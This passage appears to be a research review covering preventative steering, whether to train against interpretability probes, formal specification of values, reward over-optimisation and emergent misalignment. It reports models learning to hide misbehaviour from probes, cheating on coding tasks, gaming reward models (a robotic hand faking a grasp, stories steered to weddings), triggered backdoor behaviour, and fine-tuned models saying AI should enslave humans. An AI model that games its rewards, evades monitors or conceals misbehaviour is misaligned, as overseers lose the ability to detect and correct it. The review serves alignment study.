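Chen and Arditi examined the side effects of preventative steering on harmless data in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), and favour the technique because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also leaves a model's safety unchanged in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination, with and without steering, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

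| Model | Hallucination score with strongest steering (%) | Compliance without steering (%) | Compliance with strongest steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Fine-tuning without steering raised the hallucination scores to at least 89%, so steering suppressed only part of the trait. Steering had a much larger effect on refusals, which it did not target. Tang and colleagues think steering may largely have reversed damage from the hallucination data, since compliance was far lower after fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy.

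Steering against sycophancy changed refusals only slightly, and sometimes for the worse, as when Llama's compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength of steering changed, so a test of general ability would not have revealed any of these effects. Each result comes from a single run.

### Keeping interpretability as an independent check

Interpretability tools can also show whether other training has worked, and critics want developers to use them only for that. Penalising misbehaviour that a tool detects can teach a model to conceal it. Steven Byrnes quotes two well-known versions of the critics' argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training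 with such tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the tools to detect misbehaviour.

Nanda replies that all training uses a proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason why developers may optimise a model's outputs but not its internals, and says that whether they should optimise internals depends on facts researchers don't yet know. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough to serve as the final check, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models. Interpretability also includes many tools, so the others might still work if one kind of probe stopped working.

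A commenter on Nanda's post replies that developers who train on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations, but if they train on activations and the signs of misbehaviour disappear, they may have nothing independent left to check. The commenter also objects that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it does harm, when they should have to show first that it is safe.

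Nanda thinks other researchers could easily check whether a method damages a tool. He says that to justify a ban, they would also have to show that the method doesn't work or that the damaged tool was important. He doesn't expect leading companies to use activations in training soon, because changing their training systems would be difficult. Another commenter estimates that the change would take a few days at most.

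*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* defends probe rewards by arguing that an accurate probe mostly approves good answers. Suppose half of a model's answers involve cheating, and the probe judges 95% of each kind correctly. Then 95% of the answers it approves are honest. If training eliminated every answer the probe rejects, cheating would fall from 50% of answers to 5%. But the same probe would detect none of the remaining cheating, so developers would need another tool to measure it.

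Keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate either. In *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Taufeeque and colleagues gave models coding tasks in which cheating earned the highest reward. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even though no probe was used in training. Adding a probe penalty didn't make the models' activations change more. A new probe trained on the same kind of task still detected the cheating perfectly.

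They also found that strong enough probe and KL penalties produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat. The review suggests that such methods work best when an honest way to earn the reward is easy to find. This was true in Prasad and colleagues' experiment, where Gemma could always retract a claim it wasn't sure about.

As a compromise, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, would guide training, while slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. Goodfire admits that this is still hypothetical and that tools based on the same assumptions might fail together.

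Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward uses of these methods in language models, but he thinks a different design could avoid the problem. He compares it to human compassion. People can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to what people see. In Byrnes's account, these rewards change a person's desires but don't directly change the beliefs that triggered them, so training puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become harder to read.

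Language models have no such separation, because the same parameters store everything they learn. One commenter suggests confining the reward's effect to the parameters responsible for desires, but it isn't clear that such parameters exist. Byrnes himself says that indirect problems could remain and that the approach may be unworkable.

### Experiments that would settle the dispute

Nanda asks whether developers can still train an accurate new probe after using a frozen one in training. Wehner and Fritz's results on toxicity are encouraging, but toxicity is easy to see in text, and they recommend testing deception next. Nanda also asks whether training against a probe would damage different kinds of tools, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations). It is also unclear how much protection comes from keeping gradients out of the probe.

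The most useful experiment would train copies of one model against the same misbehaviour. One copy would learn from a text judge, one from a probe in the loss, one from a probe reward on its own activations, and one from a probe reward on a frozen copy's activations. Researchers would keep several other detectors out of training and compare their accuracy afterwards. They would also need to know independently whether the model misbehaved, since otherwise a fall in detections could mean either better behaviour or a worse detector. Some tasks should make honest success difficult, because the favourable results so far come mainly from tasks where it was easy.

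If the other tools were as accurate after probe training as after training with the text judge, the case for a general ban would be weak. A clear loss of accuracy would support Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz. Another version of the experiment should retrain the probe regularly. Nanda expects this to make training more effective but also more likely to damage other tools. Taufeeque and colleagues, however, found that it made little difference to honesty.

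The claim that activations can reveal whether a model acted for the right reason needs a separate test. Researchers could build some models that behave well everywhere and others that do so only when a prompt looks like a test. They could then reward the models using a probe meant to tell the two kinds apart, and see whether the second kind began to behave well in ordinary situations too. The probe would have to read the activations of the model in training, because a frozen copy's activations can't show why that model acted as it did.

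## Whether moral and aesthetic criteria can be specified formally

Developers who want a model to be tactful have to define tact, find a way to score replies for it, and decide whose judgement counts when people disagree. They also need the score to stay accurate after the model has trained to raise it. Solving one of these four problems can leave the others as hard as before, although people often treat them as the single problem of specifying human values. For example, a program that counts polite words gives a precise score, but a reply can use polite words to deliver an insult.

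A formal specification can be a written definition or a trained model that gives a text a numerical score. Most of the philosophical objections concern written definitions. Trained models avoid some of these objections but have another weakness, which appears when a second model is trained extensively to maximise the scores they give.

### Thin and thick concepts

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished thin ethical concepts from thick ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. Good, bad and right are thin. If we call an act bad, we condemn it but say almost nothing else about it. Thick concepts, such as kind, cruel and selfish, describe as well as evaluate. If we call an act selfish, we also say that someone put their own interests ahead of others'. Aesthetic words such as "banal" are thick too, as are most of the qualities developers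 want to train.

The natural way to formalise a thick concept is to split it into a neutral description and a verdict. Philippa Foot argued that anything that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must be rude. On that view, a program could look for behaviour that fits the description and leave the verdict to its designers, but it would still have to recognise offence and disrespect, which is most of the difficulty.

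John McDowell argued that a word like "lewd" can't be split into a neutral description plus disapproval. If it could, someone who had learned the description could apply the word correctly to new cases without understanding why anyone disapproves. McDowell thought that an outsider who couldn't even imagine the sexual morality behind the word would make mistakes, because the cases may resemble each other only from the insiders' point of view.

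Stephan Burton's analysis avoids this conclusion. On his account, "selfish" means bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. The description limits which acts could be selfish, and the circumstances determine which of those acts are. A neutral description might also match a thick word exactly without being part of its meaning, as "H₂O" matches "water". People would have to discover such a match by investigation, not just by thinking about the word.

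A trained classifier is in effect a very long neutral description, learned from examples of how people use a word. McDowell's argument is therefore a strong objection to word lists, such as the approved vocabulary in An and Du's moral reward, but a weaker one to trained classifiers. If he is right, a classifier will misjudge unfamiliar cases unless its training has given it some grasp of the outlook behind the word, which it might get from text written by people who share that outlook.

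*Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* applies Williams's distinction to AI companies, arguing that they train and test models for thin qualities (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and neglect thick ones such as integrity and accountability. A writer rewarded only with approval ratings would learn that pleasant falsehoods get higher ratings than unwelcome truths, and would need integrity to tell the truth anyway. Calling honesty thin is questionable, since philosophers usually count it as thick. But Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) make much the same criticism in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. They call helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness "empty signifiers", words that everyone approves of but different people interpret differently.

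*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward function to a contract between a developer and a model. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. For example, a clause against "harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful and what counts as bias. People manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and shared expectations fill the gaps. By this comparison, developers don't need a complete definition of kindness, provided that something reliable settles the cases their definition leaves out.

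The instruction "be helpful" combines several kinds of standard. Someone who asks for comments on a short story wants them to be true, considerate and clearly written, which are epistemic, moral and aesthetic standards respectively. A single helpfulness score merges these standards. A reply could score 6 out of 10 because it was accurate but harsh or because it was kind but wrong, and the score alone doesn't give a reward model enough information to distinguish the two cases. Developers could collect separate scores, but they would then have to choose how to weight them. The standards also interact, because wording a criticism more clearly may make it crueller.

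### Turning a concept into a score

Raters can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one, which is a major reason for using human feedback. But they still need instructions, and Kirk and colleagues found problems with both usual approaches in their survey of 95 papers. Some researchers write detailed guidelines to make raters agree, but several of them still report low agreement. Others let raters interpret words like "harmless" as they see fit, so there is no reason to expect agreement.

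The wording of the question also affects what the score measures. In two of the papers, the question was how good a summary was, given its length. Kirk and colleagues reply that if "good" is subjective, the question should be how good the summary is for a particular person.

Most of the papers that trained language models on feedback collected it from fewer than 100 people. In one project, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, and in another, five people supplied half. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Only nine of 50 papers documented their raters well. These figures cover research up to early 2023, when many companies were already using such methods in products.

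A score can be wrong before anyone trains a model on it. For example, one image reward model rated *The Scream* below typical AI-generated pictures. A score can also reward the wrong feature of a good answer, which may be why Singh's smallest model learned to use moral language but not to act morally.

### What averaging leaves out

Suppose a user asks whether their dog would have lived if they had gone to the vet sooner, and the true answer is yes. A company asks 100 people to rate three replies from 1 to 10. Sixty of them care most about candour and 40 about comfort.

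| Reply | Candour group (60 people) | Comfort group (40 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Kind evasion | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Vague answer | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

A model trained on the average ratings will tell everyone the plain truth, which 40% of people rate at 2. If the company had happened to recruit 40 people who valued candour and 60 who valued comfort, the model would have learned to evade the question. The vague answer also has a higher average rating than the evasion, although nobody likes the vague answer best.

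If the company kept the two sets of ratings apart and knew which kind of person was asking, it could give everyone a reply they rated at 9. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) show that a model can learn such differences between individuals. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Three to eight annotators labelled each tweet. For each concern, an annotator could mark the tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither.

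The researchers started with BERT, an older language model often used for classification, and added a layer with separate parameters for each annotator. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed labels and false ones. Without the extra layer, the model scored 62.6 at predicting individual annotators' labels. Giving each annotator a fixed leaning towards or away from each label raised the score to 66.8. A more flexible version that let annotators respond differently to a tweet's content reached 72.8.

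The gains were largest for purity and authority, where the annotators agreed less, and smallest for fairness. The annotators' biases also varied across moral categories. Two of them leaned the same way on care but in opposite directions on fairness.

Some of these differences may reflect labelling habits rather than moral views. One person may be more willing than another to call a tweet moral, and Ren and colleagues found that a record of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well as the learned leanings. The more flexible version improved results further, which is better evidence that people read the same tweet differently, but they had no information about the annotators' beliefs to check this against.

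The flexible version was worse than ordinary BERT at predicting a consensus label. Ren and colleagues calculated its consensus prediction by averaging its predictions for all 23 annotators, many of whom had never labelled similar tweets. Predicting each person's view is therefore a different skill from combining those views. A developer would also still have to decide whose view to follow. Adapting to each reader is reasonable for poetry, but a developer may not want a model to do this for a reader who enjoys cruelty.

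### How a good score goes bad under training

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows by example how this can happen to a score that looks reliable. In the example, a model can give three answers to a prompt, and the score mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the third answer has in abundance.

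| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the score is useful because the model nearly always answers A or B, and the score correctly ranks A above B. But C has the highest score and the lowest quality. The next table shows the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty, where a smaller β means stronger training.

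| β | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Gentle training moves probability from B to A, which is a real improvement, but strong training moves it from A to C. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

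Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against the proxies and measured how the true reward changed.

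One method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The true reward followed the formula

true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The first term, ad, is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the second, bd², is the harm from exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The harm starts small but grows faster. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward changes like this:

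| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is 4. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, d(a − b log d), with its own constants.

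Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Half of any gain in the score is then a gain in true quality, so true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after answers have become far too long.

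Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The experiment leaves out another gap, between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

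### What later work found

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate it.

The rise and fall is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a score is always too high by the same amount, it still ranks answers correctly, so choosing the best-scoring answer does no harm. Any harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training will find. The paper also describes work showing that true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

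*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained on legal reasoning became less accurate early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The KL divergence from the starting model was still only about 0.007, so staying close to that model did not prevent the decline. In a separate test on 320 examples, the fully trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Its answers were 86 words longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

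*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case in which a GPT model trained to write text with positive sentiment learned to steer every story to a wedding party. Weddings are happy occasions, so the reward model correctly scored each story as positive, but it scored each one separately and could not penalise the repetition across stories.

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the best possible improvement is roughly proportional to

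√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K is larger than about ln M, further optimisation can't bring much benefit and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion, even with unlimited optimisation.

They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula explained roughly 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward. The results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but a formula with ln M and no square root fitted almost as well. Under both formulas, each additional comparison raises the reward by less than the one before.

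Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training and build a new reward model for each round. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less.

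### The value misspecification dispute

Before today's language models, many researchers expected that specifying goals would be a central obstacle to safe AI. Several of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's examples, you wish for your mother to be far from the centre of a burning building but forget to mention that you also care about her health, and the wish comes true in a way that injures her. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which follows an order to fill a cauldron so literally that it floods the room.

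Ben Garfinkel was an early critic of such examples. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he noted that machine learning already produces behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, and asked why human preferences should be different.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) used GPT-4, then a leading model, to argue that specifying values had proved easier than MIRI expected. GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett argued that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should be more optimistic.

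Barnett argues that developers can now get a model's moral knowledge by asking for it, whereas a model that understood values privately might lie about them or say nothing. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

MIRI's researchers reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to act on the right values. Soares has written that most of the problem lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". An earlier MIRI research agenda notes that knowing sex evolved for reproduction doesn't make people disapprove of contraception. Similarly, an AI could know exactly what its designers wanted and have no desire to do it.

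Barnett accepts this distinction but argues that MIRI used to present both parts as hard. The quotations he gives support him. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and in a talk the following year he treated choosing the objective and making the AI pursue it as separate problems. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good at language so early.

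However, Barnett defines the problem as specifying a function that reflects human values accurately and that an AI can safely optimise, which requires more than good judgement. GPT-4's answers to ordinary moral questions are evidence of accuracy. They are much weaker evidence of safety under optimisation because, as Gao and colleagues' results show, a proxy can be accurate on ordinary answers but fail on those a model learns to give when trained to maximise it.

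*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more extreme version of this argument. They study an AI that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed score for outcomes. Under their assumptions, making the score safe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, whether developers write the score by hand or learn it from data. A less capable AI with the same score can be safe and useful.

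Marklund and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the assumption that maximising an arbitrary score would be far worse than acting with no knowledge at all, because the world that scores highest would look nothing like ours. The argument doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Barnett's supporters could add that a language model absorbs far more information about human values from its training text than any set of ratings contains, though nobody knows whether that is enough.

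### Whether reality corrects bad preferences

The two sides also disagree about why understanding might come more easily than good motives. Pessimists say that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A flaw in reasoning that causes mistakes about psychology will probably cause mistakes about astrophysics too, so almost any training that rewards success will help to remove it. Being less moral doesn't make anyone worse at astrophysics, so good preferences need training of their own.

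Optimists reply that in machine learning, developers choose the loss function that corrects the model. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, a model is penalized as much for a bad preference as for a false belief. The corrections also become finer as training goes on. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will lose reward on examples where it may lie to protect someone from the Nazis.

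Pessimists also argue that an AI with the wrong goal can earn as much reward in training as one with the intended goal. For example, an AI trained to want as many diamonds as possible might instead want to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that producing diamonds will help it do that, it will produce them and earn the same reward. They add that an AI with some abilities can use them to gain more, but having half of human values creates no pressure on it to acquire the other half. Developers also can't correct an AI for destroying the world, they say, because nobody would be left to do it.

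The optimists are right that training can correct any behaviour that raters notice and judge correctly. But in the diamond example there is no bad behaviour to notice, so better ratings wouldn't help. Moral errors by raters are also revealed differently from factual ones. If raters approve a false claim about a bridge's strength, the bridge's performance may eventually reveal the mistake, whereas only other people's moral judgement can reveal that they were wrong to approve a subtle cruelty.

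### Putting ethics into a Bayesian prior

*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems* proposes building ethics into a model's prior, the starting beliefs that it then updates with data. The authors hope these priors would guide a model much as moral intuitions guide people, without the rigidity of rules.

They suggest defining principles such as respect for life, collecting examples that people have labelled, and training models to score new cases. Their most detailed example is a system for medical diagnosis. Missing a fatal illness is worse than raising a false alarm, so the prior gives a serious diagnosis a probability of 0.8 and a minor one 0.2. Developers first train the system on artificial cases generated in those proportions, then on real patients' records. If the system still misses too many serious illnesses, they strengthen the prior.

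Critics reply that this proposal uses existing methods but roughly reverses the usual order of pretraining and post-training, without explaining why that would work better. The ethical content still comes from labelled examples and human feedback, so all the problems of meaning, measurement and disagreement remain.

Another problem with the diagnosis example is that it expresses a value as a false belief. Suppose the artificial data are equivalent to 100 cases, 80 of them serious, and the system then sees 10,000 real cases, 500 of them serious. It will estimate the share of serious cases as 580 out of 10,100, or 5.7%, close to the true 5%. The ethical prior therefore matters less as the system learns from more real cases. A stronger prior would preserve the caution, but only by making the system's estimates less accurate.

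A system can be both accurate and cautious, however much data it has, if its objective weights mistakes by how bad they are. For example, if missing a serious illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise the alarm whenever the probability of serious illness is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. This is an ordinary weighted objective, and its ethical content is in the number 20, which somebody still has to choose.

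The critics do see value in a more ambitious idea, a prior in the strict sense, which would assign a probability to each possible model before training. An ethical prior of this kind would require examining a network and judging how likely it is to respect life, rather than scoring its answers to sample situations. It could help where feedback is missing or mistaken, for example by making a model that merely pleases its raters less likely from the start. The proposal contains no method for building such a prior.

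### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test a prediction of McDowell's argument. They could choose a thick word such as "tactless" and a community that uses it in its own way, then train one program on the community's past judgements and give another only a neutral definition. Members would label new cases chosen to be as unlike the old ones as possible. If the program with the definition failed, but the trained one disagreed with members no more than they disagreed with each other, McDowell would be right about definitions, and developers could do without them.

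When raters disagree, developers can train a model on the average rating, train it on the majority vote, or have it adapt to each user. Researchers can measure how many people would get an answer they strongly dislike under each option, but not which option is fairest.

The most informative test of Barnett's claim would repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment using models that judge kindness or literary quality, with people supplying the true reward. These people would have plenty of time and would not see the judge's scores. Researchers would optimise against each judge much harder than any product requires and record the amount of optimisation at which real quality peaks. If more capable judges moved the peak far beyond the range developers use, Barnett's optimism would have good support. If judges became more accurate on ordinary cases while the peak hardly moved, their moral knowledge would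 be useful for answering questions but unsafe as a training target.

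## Whether training on one criterion changes other behaviour

Training a model to score well on one quality can change behaviour that the score doesn't measure, even if the score is accurate, because the network uses the same parameters for every task. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

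### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments that they began publishing in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

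The model learned to write insecure code and did so in response to more than 80% of new requests. But when asked about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology.

To measure this, the researchers asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

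Training on secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Training on the same insecure code did not cause it either when the user in each example asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers.

The researchers also trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests. A test of refusals alone could therefore miss emergent misalignment. Other tests could miss it too, because the researchers were able to train models that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word.

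The effect also appears with training data other than code. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the format of a question resembled the training examples.

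### Unpopular taste and crude answers

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training on harmless examples could have the same effect as training on insecure code, which can harm people.

Models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or examples of cheating tended to like art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike. They were also much more willing to express a preference. This led Woodruff to ask whether training an ordinary model on such tastes would make it misaligned.

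Woodruff selected some unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more. In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant names something unpopular. The prompts used to create the examples never mentioned harmful behaviour. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on Betley and colleagues' tests, roughly a third of the rate for the same model fine-tuned on insecure code.

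Popular preferences caused notably less misalignment than unpopular ones, even though the assistant expressed them in the same contexts and just as forcefully. Woodruff also tried longer answers that explained each preference, in strong and mild versions. Unpopular preferences caused misalignment even when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-32B, a model from another company.

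These experiments are good evidence that something about the preferences themselves caused the effect. They don't show that every unpopular preference would have the same effect, because some of the preferences came from models that were already misaligned. Woodruff also relied on language models to confirm that the preferences were unpopular. Surveys of people's tastes would provide a better sample.

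*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 200 harmless, correct answers that all involved excrement. Claude wrote the answers, one of which suggests that a farmer spread manure to improve crops. The author then asked the fine-tuned model Betley and colleagues' eight questions 200 times each. A few answers were harmful, such as encouraging the user to mix household cleaning products.

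A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave fewer harmful answers than the model trained on crude ones. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the crude answers probably changed the model more. The loss on them fell from about 6 nats to 1, while the loss on the ordinary answers fell from about 3 to 1. Another reader then rewrote the answers in mystical language, such as "The litter box and the one who provides it are undivided awareness." The loss on these started higher, at about 7 nats, but they caused less misalignment than the crude answers. The effect therefore seems to depend on more than how unusual the training text is.

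This work took one afternoon and used a small model. One of Betley's co-authors also pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misaligned answers 1–2% of the time on these tests.

### Why taste might affect morals

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would give the answers in its training data. A commenter on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a language model as a mixture of characters, and fine-tuning as something like updating a belief about which character is speaking.

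Suppose a contrarian character starts with a 0.1% share of a model's mixture of characters and is ten times as likely as the ordinary assistant to name an unpopular taste. Three training examples that name unpopular tastes, which need not be harmful, multiply the contrarian's odds by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, and raise its share to about 50%. If the contrarian gives harmful answers 30% of the time and the ordinary assistant never does, the model's rate of harmful answers rises to about 15%.

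This would also explain why training on insecure code had no broad effect when the user asked for that code. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would both provide it, so the examples don't favour either character. Betley and colleagues also describe supporting work by OpenAI researchers, who found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. The feature grew stronger during training on tasks such as writing insecure code, then became active on unrelated questions.

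The weakness of this explanation is that someone can usually think of a suitable character after seeing the results. A commenter on Woodruff's post suggests experiments whose results the explanation would predict in advance. The assistant could admit its taste with embarrassment, or the user could ask for an unpopular opinion, so that giving one is helpful. The conversation could also take place among doom metal fans, where praising a gloomy band is normal and praising Taylor Swift is provocative. If the inferred character causes the effect, the first two changes should reduce it, and among doom metal fans popular tastes should cause more misalignment than unpopular ones.

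Another commenter argues that moral, factual and aesthetic judgements share a structure, because each concerns what someone ought to do or believe. On this view, a model trained on bad taste also moves towards bad morals because it does not cleanly separate the two. The commenter attributes this to the model optimising a single utility function. This poorly describes fine-tuning on examples, which only makes the example answers more probable. A model could still use some of the same parameters to represent approval of a song and approval of an act. Woodruff's mild, carefully explained preferences fit this account slightly better than the idea that the model is imitating someone who wants to provoke people.

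The model may also have learned to give unpopular answers, some of which are harmful. Selling fake designer handbags, for instance, is both unpopular and wrong. A commenter suggests testing this by asking about cases where popular advice is bad. Claude regards "follow your passion" as popular but poor career advice. A model that had learned to give unpopular answers would reject this advice, while one that had learned to give harmful answers would recommend it. Woodruff didn't run this test, so a preference for unpopular answers may still explain some of the 15.9%.

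*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning removes the inhibitions developers added in post-training, so the model reverts towards a plain text predictor. Two of Betley and colleagues' results count against this as the main explanation. Models trained to comply with harmful requests lost some inhibitions but did not become broadly misaligned. A base model, which had not been through that post-training, also gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code.

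### How common and how strong the effect is

Studies disagree about which models develop emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found it in every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The training data may explain part of the difference, since Soligo and colleagues designed new datasets to produce misalignment more reliably.

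The amount of misalignment researchers find also depends on how they judge the answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* tested Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on ordinary datasets, including medical questions, customer support and fiction. The usual AI judge marked many answers as misaligned for the wrong reasons. For example, a model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story because it was still writing fiction, not because it had become more inclined to cause harm. With a judge told to ignore such cases, only the finance and fiction datasets produced any emergent misalignment, and the amounts were small and limited to certain types of question.

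*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models after training on thirteen datasets and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, so the rate alone can miss important differences. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports a similar difference between models trained on those two kinds of data.

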